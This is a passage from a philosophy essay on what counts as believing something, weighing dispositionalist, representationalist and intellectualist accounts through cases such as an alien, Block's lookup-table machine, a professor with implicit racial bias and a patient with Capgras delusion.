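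Most readers will probably agree about both. But Schwitzgebel describes the alien as having human feelings and inferences, so their agreement doesn't show that behaviour would be enough. They may also picture an alien with merely unfamiliar insides, such as a crystal brain, rather than one that reacts without any reasoning.

His other argument concerns why anyone wants to know what people believe. Suppose we kept the word "belief" for people whose minds have the usual internal design, and said that people with the same dispositions but a different design "schmelieve" things. Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Someone choosing a birthday present for either of them would need a third word for what they have in common. Since she can't see the internal design of new acquaintances, she would use this third word for them as well. It would soon replace the other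 two, and Schwitzgebel thinks its meaning is what "belief" meant, or should have meant, all along.

A critic could reply that fool's gold isn't gold, even if shoppers might find it useful to have a word for everything that looks like gold. Schwitzgebel has to answer that belief is different because we care about what people would do, feel and infer, and about their internal design only so far as it supports these.

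On this account, however, Rudolfo's normal behaviour does not settle what he believes, because nobody knows whether he has any experiences. If he has none, he is at best an in-between case according to Schwitzgebel, since he fits an important part of the pattern but departs sharply from another. "Superficial" in Schwitzgebel's sense therefore covers experiences as well as behaviour that others can observe.

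### Belief as a stored representation

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think this account of belief leaves out what a science of belief should explain. Schwitzgebel's 2022 article *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* summarises their objection. If Rudolfo's belief is an inner representation that the form is due on April 15, retrieving it can cause him to start work in March. People can also generally believe whatever they can say, which makes sense if speech and belief use the same representations. A list of dispositions describes these facts but doesn't explain them.

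Their own account has two parts. One is a version of representationalism on which representations are literally stored and have a structure. Fodor had argued for structure from what he called systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. We would expect this if both thoughts combine the same parts in a different order, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a separate, unstructured state.

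The structure need not resemble a sentence. Maps also have parts that can be rearranged. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every other place at once, whereas someone with a list of sentences would have to work out each new distance. But it is harder to see how one map could represent contradictory beliefs, or the belief that there are some lakes east of the mountain without specifying how many.

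The other part of their account is psychofunctionalism. Lewis defined belief using platitudes that everyone knows, whereas psychofunctionalists define it using generalisations that cognitive scientists discover, including surprising ones. Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The Science of Belief*, compare this with gold, which people identified by its look and feel before chemists found out what it is. Porot and Mandelbaum also review evidence about how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed.

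The evidence on how people acquire beliefs comes from experiments in which participants read unfamiliar sentences, such as one stating that corn is Angola's second major export, and learn whether each is true or false. Some do another mental task at the same time. On a later test, the distracted participants tend to misremember false sentences as true, but not true ones as false. If people first considered a sentence neutrally and then made an effort to accept or reject it, distraction should interfere with both. Porot and Mandelbaum conclude that taking in a sentence automatically produces a belief, and that only rejecting it takes effort.

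One could object that the distracted readers keep a memory of the sentence, not a belief. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that people go on to use the information as a premise in further reasoning, as they do with any other belief. This is a good reply, but a dispositionalist can accept it too, since she thinks whatever guides inference and action is on its way to being a belief. The two sides disagree about sentences that people reject. Mandelbaum holds that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it even after dismissing it as absurd, because the representation is stored and has begun to influence her thinking. On his view, she also believes that dogs are not made of paper. Schwitzgebel accepts that she may have a representation that dogs are made of paper, but denies that this representation is a belief.

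To study how beliefs change, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave male college students a pill of powdered milk, supposedly to test its effect on memory. They told some students that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them and some that it had no side effects. The students then wrote essays in favour of banning controversial speakers from campus, which most students opposed at the time. The experimenters told some to write the essay and asked others to do so voluntarily. Those who had a choice were generally more likely to end up supporting a ban, but those who thought the pill would make them tense changed their minds as rarely as the students who had no choice. The usual explanation is that people feel uneasy when they have freely argued against their own opinion and change the opinion to remove the unease, but that students who could blame the pill for their unease had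 no need to change.

Nobody could have found this result by listing platitudes. It shows that beliefs interact with feelings in lawlike ways, but not that each belief is a separate stored representation. A dispositionalist can say that the same students lost one pattern of dispositions and acquired another, and can look to psychologists to explain the change. Schwitzgebel compares the demand for stored representations with insisting that every extravert has an inner switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing would explain why she talks to strangers. Something inside her does explain it, but extraversion is the pattern of dispositions, not the inner cause. He doesn't rule out that people may turn out to have a stored representation for each belief, but he denies that the evidence shows this or that the definition of belief should depend on it.

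Porot and Mandelbaum's evidence on storage supports their view more strongly. When people estimate the same quantity twice, such as the percentage of the world's roads that are in India, the average of their two estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either one alone, and the improvement is greater if they wait longer between estimates. This suggests that people keep separate bodies of information and consult different ones at different times. A dispositionalist could describe this result but would have had no reason to expect it.

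### A machine that answers from a table

These accounts would disagree most sharply about Rudolfo if his insides turned out to be like those of a machine that Block described in 1981. Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant roughly the possession of thought or reason. Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mainly by picking out key words and returning a stock response. It had no intelligence, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

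Block therefore improved the behaviourist's definition before attacking it. In his version, something is intelligent if it has the *capacity* to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type, so a being that is paralysed or doesn't care to answer can still be intelligent. Chisholm's objection does not refute this definition. Someone who does not expect rain may carry an umbrella for another reason, but something unintelligent could not keep up a sensible conversation on every subject just because it strongly wanted to seem intelligent.

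Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its replies in a stored list of conversations. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many conversations of that length. In the thought experiment, a large team has listed all of those in which one party's replies are sensible and stored the list in the machine. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When she answers, it finds a conversation that begins with the same three lines and types the fourth. If she mentions dark clouds and a silk suit, it types advice to take an umbrella without working out that rain would spoil the suit, because someone on the team already did that when compiling the list.

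No one could build this machine. If the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each of twenty turns, she could produce 10⁶⁰ different sequences, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, since a definition of intelligence has to fit possible cases as well as actual ones. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information, a view he called psychologism.

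A behaviourist might reply that the machine's behaviour already distinguishes it from us. It can't detect whether the sky is cloudy, and it has no information about today's news unless the team foresaw it. But we can imagine a larger table that pairs every possible series of camera and microphone signals over a lifetime with suitable body movements. Suppose Rudolfo has such a table inside him. He looks at the sky, picks up his umbrella and files his clients' forms by April 15.

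For a behaviourist, the Rudolfo with the table still has all his beliefs, and an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour has to agree. Both must then credit a being with beliefs about tax law when all it does is find a matching entry and copy the next line. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block uses "liberalism" for the fault of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. A behaviourist could fairly reply that our intuitions about a table of this size are unreliable, but the same doubt would apply to our intuitions about Schwitzgebel's alien.

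Lewis's definition gives a less certain answer. The small theory about rain requires two states that work together, one that clouds tend to cause and one that suits tend to cause. The table machine seems to have only one state that matters, its current place in the table, which depends on everything that has happened to it. One could group all the places from which it would behave as if rain were coming, and call that group a state. If such groups can be causes, the machine may fit the theory, and Lewis would have to call it a believer. If they can't, he can deny that it has beliefs, but then he needs to say what makes something a genuine state, and common-sense platitudes are not much help with that. Even if he could say, he would still face another of Block's examples, a body run by a network of tiny people whose activities exactly reproduce the causal roles of our mental states. Every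 role is filled, so functionalists have to accept that this creature has beliefs, and many do.

Schwitzgebel can say that the Rudolfo with the table is at best an in-between believer if he feels nothing. (Schwitzgebel calls the pattern without the experience belief*.) This verdict is reasonable, but it depends entirely on experience. If the table-driven Rudolfo somehow did feel alarm on April 16, and conclusions did cross his mind at the right moments, he would believe as fully as anyone, even though he had never worked anything out. Whether he feels anything also seems to depend on what is inside him. If so, the deep facts that Schwitzgebel removed from the definition of belief still determine whether a being can satisfy it.

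Representationalists can easily deny that the machine has beliefs. The sentence "It will rain" occurs in the table an enormous number of times, but the machine never uses it as a premise or combines it with a separate record of what it wants. It only matches whole histories. Their account has more trouble with the original Rudolfo, whose insides are unknown. Suppose that he reasons perfectly well but never misremembers a false sentence as true, however distracted he is, and never changes his opinions to relieve unease. If belief is whatever obeys the laws of human psychology, he has no beliefs about tax law, which is hard to accept. Porot and Mandelbaum acknowledge this problem, which philosophers call chauvinism, and note that common-sense functionalism can face it too. Psychofunctionalists could drop the human quirks and keep only general laws, such as that perception and inference produce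 beliefs and that beliefs serve as premises, but these are close to the platitudes that Lewis started from.

Block himself rejected chauvinism. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles, as if another engineer had designed them. He thought they were obviously intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of inner process but doesn't require other beings to share ours.

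That seems the right way to treat Rudolfo. A believer needs states that it can keep, change one at a time and combine in new ways, because otherwise nothing in it plays the role that beliefs play in reasoning. It doesn't matter whether these states are made of neurons, resemble sentences or are prone to the errors that psychologists find in students. Rudolfo's neighbours also have better evidence of such states than Block's example suggests. A lookup table large enough to get him through a year of clients, football and local politics would not fit inside him or his spacecraft, so he must be working out at least some of his answers as he goes.

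## A person who sincerely says one thing and acts on another

Rudolfo's words and deeds matched, but nobody knew what was inside him. Juliet has an ordinary human brain, and the difficulty is that she says one thing and does another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel describes her as a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equal intelligence across races compelling, and argues for it sincerely and vehemently. Yet on the first day of term her black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when a white or Asian student does, although her black students make good points just as often. The bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee she needs more evidence to see that a black applicant is clever, and she expects less wit from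 a black cashier.

Juliet isn't lying, and she need not be deceiving herself. She may know that her actions don't match what she says and try to correct them, for instance by interpreting black students' comments generously, which sometimes turns into condescension. A stopped watch or a change of plan might have explained why the traveller ordered dessert, but nothing similar explains Juliet's behaviour. Her case therefore raises the question of whether she believes that all races are equally intelligent.

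### Taking her at her word

Juliet sincerely says that black people are not less intelligent, but she acts as if they were. Intellectualists say that she believes what she says. Their best reason is that she reached this view by weighing evidence, relies on it when she reasons carefully, and would presumably give it up if the evidence changed. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman adds that if Juliet believed black people were less intelligent, it would make sense to call her ignorant and show her the research, but she already knows the research.

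Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions to her are mixed. We can praise her for judging the research well, but we would hesitate to praise her for deep egalitarian convictions. We can also criticise her for what she assumes about the student in front of her, much as we would criticise someone who held the racist belief.

If Juliet's reactions don't come from a belief, an intellectualist still has to say where they come from. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) attributes such reactions to a different state, which she calls alief. One of her examples is the Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends seventy feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. Visitors must believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it. But a reporter saw one woman clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other.

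An alief is a cluster of associations that something in a person's surroundings or thoughts sets off together. It typically includes a representation (a very long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to move (get back). Gendler argues that doubt and forgetfulness can't explain her cases. People throw darts less accurately at a picture of someone they like, but they aren't relieved afterwards that their friend is unhurt. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, and she rummaged in her bag for the wallet while telling him she had left it behind.

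Believing something involves taking it to be true, but Gendler thinks that alief doesn't. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people saw sugar poured into two bottles and chose which one to label "sodium cyanide". They were then reluctant to eat sugar from that bottle. In a later version the label read "not sodium cyanide", and people were still reluctant. Their reluctance can't have come from believing the label, so the word "cyanide" was enough to put them off.

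On this account, Juliet believes that the races are equal, but seeing a black student sets off an alief that lowers her expectations. The account explains trembling on a glass walkway better than it explains biased grading. Schwitzgebel agrees that a frightened visitor to the walkway believes the glass will hold, because only a narrow range of her reactions suggests otherwise. Juliet's bias, however, also affects her conclusions about essays and job applicants. An association might lower her expectations before she starts reading, but the grade is a judgement, and she could give reasons for it. In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's own cases.

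### Whether only what we can say is intelligent enough to be a belief

Gendler has a further reason for not calling Juliet's bias a belief, which is that beliefs change at once when the evidence does, whereas habits change slowly. This is one version of an argument that Jack Marley-Payne sets out, in order to reject it, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*:

1. Beliefs are intelligent states. A reflex guides behaviour, but it is too crude to be a belief.
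2. Only the states that people express in speech and conscious judgement are intelligent enough.
3. So only those states are beliefs.

In Gendler's version, a state is intelligent if it responds to evidence. Marley-Payne answers that no standard of responsiveness separates what people say from the rest of what guides them. If a belief must respond to all the evidence, or respond uniformly, or respond immediately, then many sincerely stated opinions aren't beliefs. Rich's opinion that there is nothing wrong with eating meat doesn't respond to all the evidence, because no description of a slaughterhouse changes his mind, though a visit to one would. Sam, a teenager, doesn't respond uniformly, because he changes his opinion about what it takes to get a job when his friends correct him, but not when his parents tell him the same thing. Thomas doesn't respond immediately, because he has to read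 a watertight proof several times before he accepts that there are different sizes of infinity.

If a belief instead need only respond to some evidence, then many states that people can't put into words qualify. A baseball fielder can't say where the ball will land, but he sees its path and runs to the right place. Bias can respond to evidence too. Shook and Fazio found in 2008 that white students who shared a room with a black student became less biased on implicit measures while they lived together. Such a bias may respond to knowing a black person but change little when someone is told that black people are not inferior, just as Rich would respond to a visit but ignores descriptions.

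In a 1978 version of the argument, Stich counts a state as intelligent if it combines freely with others in inference. A linguist might unconsciously follow a rule of grammar, and also believe that if English has that rule then Noam Chomsky is mistaken, yet be unable to infer that he is. Her unconscious grasp of the rule is therefore not a belief. Marley-Payne agrees about grammar but denies that every unspoken state is so isolated. In the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer kept Rafael Nadal on one side of the court with three backhands, hit two hard shots to the other side, and won the point with a sharply angled return. He drew on what he knew about Nadal, his own abilities and the state of the court, without time to deliberate.

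People often fail to combine the opinions they state. For example, many people can't think of a four-letter English word that ends in E-N-Y, though they can immediately spell "deny" when asked.

The philosopher Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" because he thinks they enter into some inferences, but too few to be beliefs. Marley-Payne replies that stated opinions are patchy too. Schwitzgebel agrees with almost everything in Marley-Payne's paper, but says in a published comment that intellectualists could still argue that our stated opinions are *substantially more* responsive to reasons than our habits are. They may be right, but a difference of degree is a poor basis for saying that Juliet fully believes in equality and that her bias is not a belief at all.

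Marley-Payne's examples of Federer and the fielder show that unspoken states can be intelligent enough to be beliefs, but not that Juliet's low expectations are. That depends on whether her expectations work together with other things she knows. In real hiring decisions, such expectations probably do work this way. When employers unconsciously mark down a CV because of the name at the top, they must be using information about which names are common among black people.

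### Believing what she acts on, or both things at once

The philosopher David Hunter holds that someone can believe what she rejects, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, although she judges that belief to be false. Schwitzgebel disagrees with this view but has some sympathy for it. If he had to attribute one of the two beliefs to her, he would choose the racist one, because it captures more of her daily behaviour. Her students and colleagues mostly need to know how she will treat them, and she seldom debates the subject.

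Peter Carruthers's work suggests a more radical argument for the same answer. He thinks that what we call conscious thoughts are sensory images, usually of spoken sentences. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* applies this view to a biased woman called Jo. If all belief is unconscious, she has no conscious belief in equality that could override her bias, and she believes what her conduct shows. This conclusion seems premature, because on the same account, hearing oneself say something inwardly can produce new unconscious beliefs. Juliet has been telling herself for years that the races are equal, so she may have come to believe it unconsciously.

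Some of Juliet's actions fit her egalitarian view. Keith Frankish, in his comment on *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, imagines her campaigning for rules that ensure fair grading and willingly following them. Her bias also shows in her speech, when she remarks that some student isn't very bright. Frankish concludes that both states guide her words and deeds, and that which one guides her depends on whether she consciously recalls her egalitarian view.

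He thinks that both states are beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs could hardly last long in one system of reasoning, so he suggests that they belong to separate systems, one conscious and effortful and the other automatic, and that each system needs to be consistent only with itself. This would explain how Juliet could agree with a black student's essay on racial equality while giving it too low a grade. His proposal also implies that argument is more likely to change her conscious belief than her automatic one, and that anyone who wants her to act on the conscious one should tell her to stop and think before she grades.

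Marley-Payne accepts that the mind has compartments but doubts that there are only two. Snap judgements can conflict with considered ones, and mental images with verbal descriptions. He prefers to say that a person believes something relative to a task. Juliet could believe in equality relative to debating it but not relative to marking essays. However, the more tasks he distinguishes, the closer his account comes to a list of what Juliet does in each situation. Schwitzgebel has a similar objection to the claim that she believes both in equality and in its opposite. He finds the claim confusing until someone explains in which respects she reacts as an egalitarian and in which she doesn't, and then he can't see what it adds to the explanation.

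Describing Juliet as divided would be more informative if psychologists found that she had two stores of information that rarely interact. Experiments in which people guess the same quantity twice suggest that such stores exist. But Juliet notices her bias, tries to correct it and sometimes overcorrects. That much interaction between her two sides is hard to reconcile with separate stores.

### Between believing and not believing

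Schwitzgebel thinks the best answer to what Juliet believes is a detailed description of her reactions. If believing something is having a cluster of dispositions, then she has many of the dispositions that go with believing in equality and lacks many others. She affirms equality inwardly as well as aloud, and blatant racism shocks her, but her spontaneous judgements of people don't fit that belief. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing and not believing. He compares her to Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Anyone describing Villia carefully will explain this rather than call her honest or dishonest.

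A yes or no answer may be good enough for a particular purpose. Someone organising a debate can say that Juliet believes the races are equal, and a black student advising a friend about her course can fairly say that she doesn't. A single credence, such as 60 per cent, would not work as a general answer, because Juliet is certain of equality in an argument but in the classroom reacts as if it were false.

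We excused Joe's silence about his beer because he had a reason to keep quiet. Juliet has no such reason for being surprised when a black student is clever, so we can't excuse her reactions in the same way. If we excused every reaction that didn't fit a belief, attributing the belief to someone would give us no information about how they were likely to react.

Schwitzgebel's in-between view leads him to accept that a person can know something without fully believing it. In another of his cases, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, but he drives towards it anyway on each of the next two days. His wife could reasonably tell him, "You know the bridge is closed." Schwitzgebel agrees that Ben knows this but considers him only an in-between believer, because he takes knowledge to be a capacity and belief a tendency. This conflicts with the view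 of most epistemologists that nobody can know something without believing it.

It seems simpler to say that Ben believes the bridge is closed but keeps forgetting to use the information, since he would turn around if reminded. "In between" describes Juliet better than Ben, because no reminder would stop her from being surprised.

### Whether we may choose what "belief" means

In his 2017 essay, Schwitzgebel gives a different kind of argument against intellectualism, based on what the word "belief" is for. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who says with complete sincerity that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. Daniel corners a busser at a diner to say that clearing tables is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and both of them can tell that it rings false. He listens more respectfully to people who look prosperous than to people who look poor.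 The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In some cases the facts allow more than one classification. It would be unreasonable to call a coffee mug a person, but one could reasonably go either way about an enhanced chimpanzee.
2. Whether someone like Daniel or Juliet believes what she says is a case of this kind.
3. In such cases we may choose the classification that best serves our interests and values.
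4. "Belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so it should name the most important thing that it could plausibly name.
5. How people generally act, think and react matters more than what they would endorse on reflection.
6. So "belief" should name the general pattern, and "judgement" can name what they endorse.

Schwitzgebel's main concern is self-examination. If Daniel is an intellectualist, he can find out what he believes by asking himself whether poor workers deserve respect, and he will like the answer. If belief includes conduct, he also has to think about how he treats waiters.

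Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones suspect that this would make people defensive. They think Daniel would be more likely to change if someone told him that of course he believes in equal respect, and then pointed out his reactions that don't fit that belief. Schwitzgebel finds the evidence on confronting prejudice too mixed to decide the matter. Marley-Payne adds that we should consider the people whom bias harms, who may find it easier to organise against discriminatory beliefs than against unfortunate reactions in people with good beliefs.

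A more basic objection is that none of this bears on what Juliet actually believes, because the idea that we don't believe what we fail to live by might do us good without being true. Schwitzgebel replies that he allows a choice only where the facts leave one open. But an opponent can deny that they do here. Porot and Mandelbaum, who leave it to psychologists to discover what belief is, could say that Juliet's case looks open only because we don't yet know enough about her mind.

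The objection is right about part of the dispute. Experiments are needed to determine whether Juliet's reactions come from associations or from a stored representation that she reasons with, and deciding how to use the word "belief" can't settle that. But Gendler and Schwitzgebel could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether Juliet believes in equality. That disagreement does seem to be about how to use the word.

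The practical argument for having "belief" cover conduct is modest, because Daniel could be an intellectualist and still examine his conduct. Schwitzgebel concedes this but replies that philosophers would probably pay attention to conduct sooner if they used the word that way, though this is a guess about philosophers. Juliet's mixed dispositions are a better reason to call her an in-between case.

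### What tests of bias predict

Schwitzgebel made Juliet up, so her case can't show how common such people are. Psychologists have tried to measure bias without relying on what people say about themselves. In one kind of test, participants respond to a word that appears just after another word. Most respond faster to "lazy" after "black" than after "white", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*. In the better-known Implicit Association Test, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, black faces share a key with unpleasant words and white faces share a key with pleasant ones, and in another the pairing is reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed between the rounds as a measure of implicit bias.

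In 2009 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports on whether the Implicit Association Test predicts what people do. Across all topics, test scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with measures of behaviour, judgement and physiological response, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For behaviour between black and white people the correlation was about 0.24, compared with 0.12 for what people said about their own attitudes. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues analysed 46 reports on race and ethnicity, found a correlation of only about 0.15, and concluded that the test predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. Squaring the test's two correlations for race gives the share of the variation in behaviour associated with test scores, about 6 per cent in the first analysis and 2 per cent in the second.

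A poor score is therefore weak evidence that someone resembles Juliet. Schwitzgebel says that it may not justify calling a person racist in the way Juliet is, though it might cast doubt on how deep that person's egalitarianism goes. The low correlations also count against treating the test as a detector of hidden beliefs, since a belief should affect what people do in many situations. They don't show that people rarely discriminate, because the test may be a poor measure of whatever makes them do so. The results give intellectualism little support either, because what people say about their attitudes also predicts their behaviour weakly.

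The results do not change the philosophical question about Juliet, because Schwitzgebel described her by her conduct rather than by a test score. A colleague could check whether a real professor is like Juliet by regrading the professor's student essays without seeing the names and comparing the marks.

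## A patient who calls his wife an impostor and goes on living with her

A man known as DS suffered a brain injury in a traffic accident. Within a year he had recovered his speech, his intelligence and most of his social skills, but he kept telling his doctors, family and friends that impostors had replaced his parents. When the researchers William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran, who published his case in 1997, asked him about his father, DS said, "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father."

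DS had Capgras syndrome, a rare condition in which a person insists that a double has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. Hirstein and Ramachandran thought that his brain still recognised faces but no longer produced the usual feeling of familiarity. When they showed him photographs, his skin's sweat response was no larger for his parents than for strangers.

Capgras patients stick to their claim when given evidence against it, but most of them do little about the supposed impostor. DS didn't run away from his supposed impostors, call the police or go looking for his real parents. Patients typically go on living with the "double" and don't seem horrified or bereaved, though a few have attacked the person they took for an impostor. Unlike Juliet, whose words were reasonable but whose conduct was the problem, DS behaves ordinarily but makes bizarre claims.

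### A belief, an imagining or something in between

Psychiatrists officially count delusions as beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Delusion*, the last two editions of the American diagnostic manual define a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that the patient firmly maintains against the evidence. The definition has known faults. For example, a jealous man's delusion that his wife is unfaithful could happen to be true. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre (2026), in *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, adds that calling delusions fixed and false isn't always useful in practice, because many beliefs can't be shown to be false. The manual was also written to help diagnose patients, and was never meant to settle what a belief is.

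Philosophers who doubt that DS believes what he says argue that his delusion lacks much of a belief's functional role, because it doesn't respond to evidence or produce the expected actions and emotions.

Lisa Bortolotti argues that delusions are beliefs, if anomalous ones. Plenty of ordinary beliefs also resist evidence and conflict with a person's other beliefs, she says, so irrationality can't disqualify a delusion. This is a good answer to the objection about evidence, but a weaker one to the objection about conduct. A superstitious gambler ignores the evidence too, but he acts on his belief by blowing on the dice, while the patient goes on living with the wife he calls an impostor.

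Gregory Currie denies that delusions are beliefs. On his view, the patient imagines that a double has replaced his wife and mistakes this imagining for a belief. That would explain why he doesn't search for her, since people don't search for someone whose disappearance they have only imagined. He could also be sincere, because he is wrong about his own state of mind. But people can usually tell when they are imagining something, so Currie has to explain why a patient who can generally do this makes the same mistake about his wife for years. Andy Egan proposes a new state, "bimagination", that mixes features of belief and imagination.

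Schwitzgebel judges this case much as he judged Juliet's. He thinks that when someone's reactions depart this far from the usual pattern, we must either stop talking about belief or accept that there is no definite answer to what the person believes.

### What people say about Don

Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, tested whether people outside philosophy agree that failing to act on a supposed belief counts against having it. They recruited participants online in the United States and told them about Don, who has a brain injury like DS's and then says that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine.

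In their first experiment, 121 people read one of two endings. In one, Don still ate with Katherine, went to the cinema with her and shared her bed. In the other, he refused to do any of this. Some participants answered whether Don believes that Katherine is an impostor, and others whether he thinks so "at least on some level". In every group, between 90 and 100 per cent said yes, and Don's behaviour made no detectable difference.

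This experiment had only about thirty people in each group, and nearly all of them said yes, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017) found such an effect in 5,554 answers to similar stories from people in 22 countries. When Don avoided Katherine, 91 per cent said he believed she was an impostor. When he went on living with her as before, 80 per cent still said so. Participants in Iran were evenly divided about whether Don believed it when he stayed. In Guangzhou, China, his staying lowered the figure by 34 percentage points, to barely more than half.

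Rose and colleagues infer from these results that people, perhaps in every culture, first consider what someone sincerely asserts and take conduct into account only if there is no sincere assertion. They call this order "lexicographic", because in a dictionary the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. But the rule is too strict for their own figures. If people disregarded conduct once they had an assertion, conduct would have made no difference, but it made some difference in 16 of the 26 samples. It would be safer to say that sincere assertion outweighs conduct for most people who read this story.

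The second experiment in the American series varied how often Don spoke. All 202 participants read that he carried on with married life as usual. In one version he told Katherine only once that she was an impostor, and in another he said it every day. Each participant rated one statement about him on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Rose and colleagues reported these averages:

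| Statement about Don | He says it once | He says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| He believes that she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| He thinks that she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| He believes that she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| He thinks that she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

The averages of 0.19 and −0.35 are too close to zero to count as agreement or disagreement. Don's daily life with Katherine is the same in both columns, so the difference in people's answers came from what he said.

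The paper concludes that frequent assertion is a stronger sign of belief than a long record of conduct. But if Don says something strange only once, readers may suppose that he was briefly confused and has recovered, while daily repetition shows that he hasn't changed his mind. Repetition may therefore affect readers partly because it shows that his state has lasted, which a functionalist would also count as evidence of belief.

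People seem willing to attribute contradictory states to Don. When he speaks every day, they tend to agree that he thinks Katherine is an impostor and also that he thinks she is his wife. Different participants had rated the two statements, so in a third experiment 55 people rated both. The averages for "thinks" were again above zero, at 1.63 for the impostor and 0.70 for the wife, though averages don't show how many individuals agreed with both. When the statements used "believes", people attributed only the delusion to him.

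Participants might have chosen "believes" only because they had no better option, so a fourth experiment let 137 people say instead that Don was "just imagining" it. When the alternative was "at least on some level thinks", 90 per cent chose "thinks". But when the alternatives were "actually believes" and "just imagines", only 63 per cent chose belief. The majority disagreed with Currie, but the 37 per cent who chose imagining are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that people see delusions as stereotypical beliefs. Participants also said that Don should not believe it given his evidence, so the reason they called it a belief wasn't that they found it reasonable.

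The last experiment, with 120 people, concerned an office worker who tells his boss that he is really a foreign spy. People were more willing to attribute the belief to him when he said this daily, whether the story described him as having a psychiatric disorder or a passion for mystery novels. They took about eleven seconds to answer in either case, so they don't seem to have hesitated more when he had the disorder.

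These results support intellectualism as a description of how most people judge a case like Don's, but they don't show that people always judge belief by what someone says. Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked people about a well-meaning but biased professor much like Juliet. While 63 per cent said she *knew* that the students she was biased against were as capable as the others, only 23 per cent said she *believed* it. Other researchers suspect that moral disapproval of her affected the answers. Readers have less reason to disapprove of Don, and they can readily excuse conduct that doesn't match his words because of his injury.

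### Thin and thick belief

Participants were more willing to agree that Don "thinks" Katherine is his wife than that he "believes" it. In *Belief through thick and thin*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013) propose to explain such differences by distinguishing thin belief from thick belief. To have a thin belief that P is just to represent P as true and store it as information. A thick belief adds emotion or motivation. For example, the person may be glad that P is true, feel committed to it, openly affirm it or pursue aims that make sense if P is true. Every thick belief includes a thin one, but a person can have only the thin one. They suggest that "at least on some level thinks" brings thin belief to mind, while "believes" often brings thick belief to mind.

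On this account, Don has a thick belief that Katherine is an impostor, because he affirms it every day. He also has a thin belief that she is his wife, which shows in how he lives.

Buckwalter and colleagues tested the distinction with a story about Karen, whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but in a physics exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true. Only 11 per cent of participants said she believes the earth revolves around the sun, while 66 per cent said she thinks so at least on some level. In another version Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, and 61 per cent then said she believes it. Changing either the wording of the question or what Karen says had a large effect on the answers, as the distinction predicts.

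However, the words "at least on some level" may simply make people more willing to attribute belief. Asked the ordinary question, 47 per cent of those who read the original story said that Karen knows the earth revolves around the sun, but 80 per cent said yes when a follow-up asked whether she knows it "at least on some level". Nobody concludes from this that there is thin knowledge as well as thick. The phrase doesn't make people agree to everything, since only 28 per cent said that a student who picks an exam answer at random thinks on some level that it is correct. Still, people could be giving all these answers using one concept of belief, which they apply more or less strictly.

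The definition of thick belief also leaves Don's case unclear. He affirms that Katherine is an impostor, but he pursues the aims of a man who is married to her. Either of these can make a belief thick, so he may thickly believe both that she is an impostor and that she is his wife.

### Dividing belief in two

The distinction between thin and thick belief is meant to describe how people ordinarily think about belief, whereas pluralism is a claim about minds. If pluralists are right, there are two answers to what Don believes about his wife, and the three verdicts on delusion conflict only because each rests on the assumption that there is a single answer.

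Ronald de Sousa drew an early version of the distinction in 1971, arguing that belief comes in degrees but assent is all or nothing. A traveller with a credence of 0.75 that her train leaves at ten can say "It leaves at ten", which doesn't express her degree of confidence. He compared assent to a bet on the truth. Olsen (2014), in *Would You Believe That?*, describes it as a leap over an acceptable amount of uncertainty, which makes what a speaker says more definite than the belief behind it.

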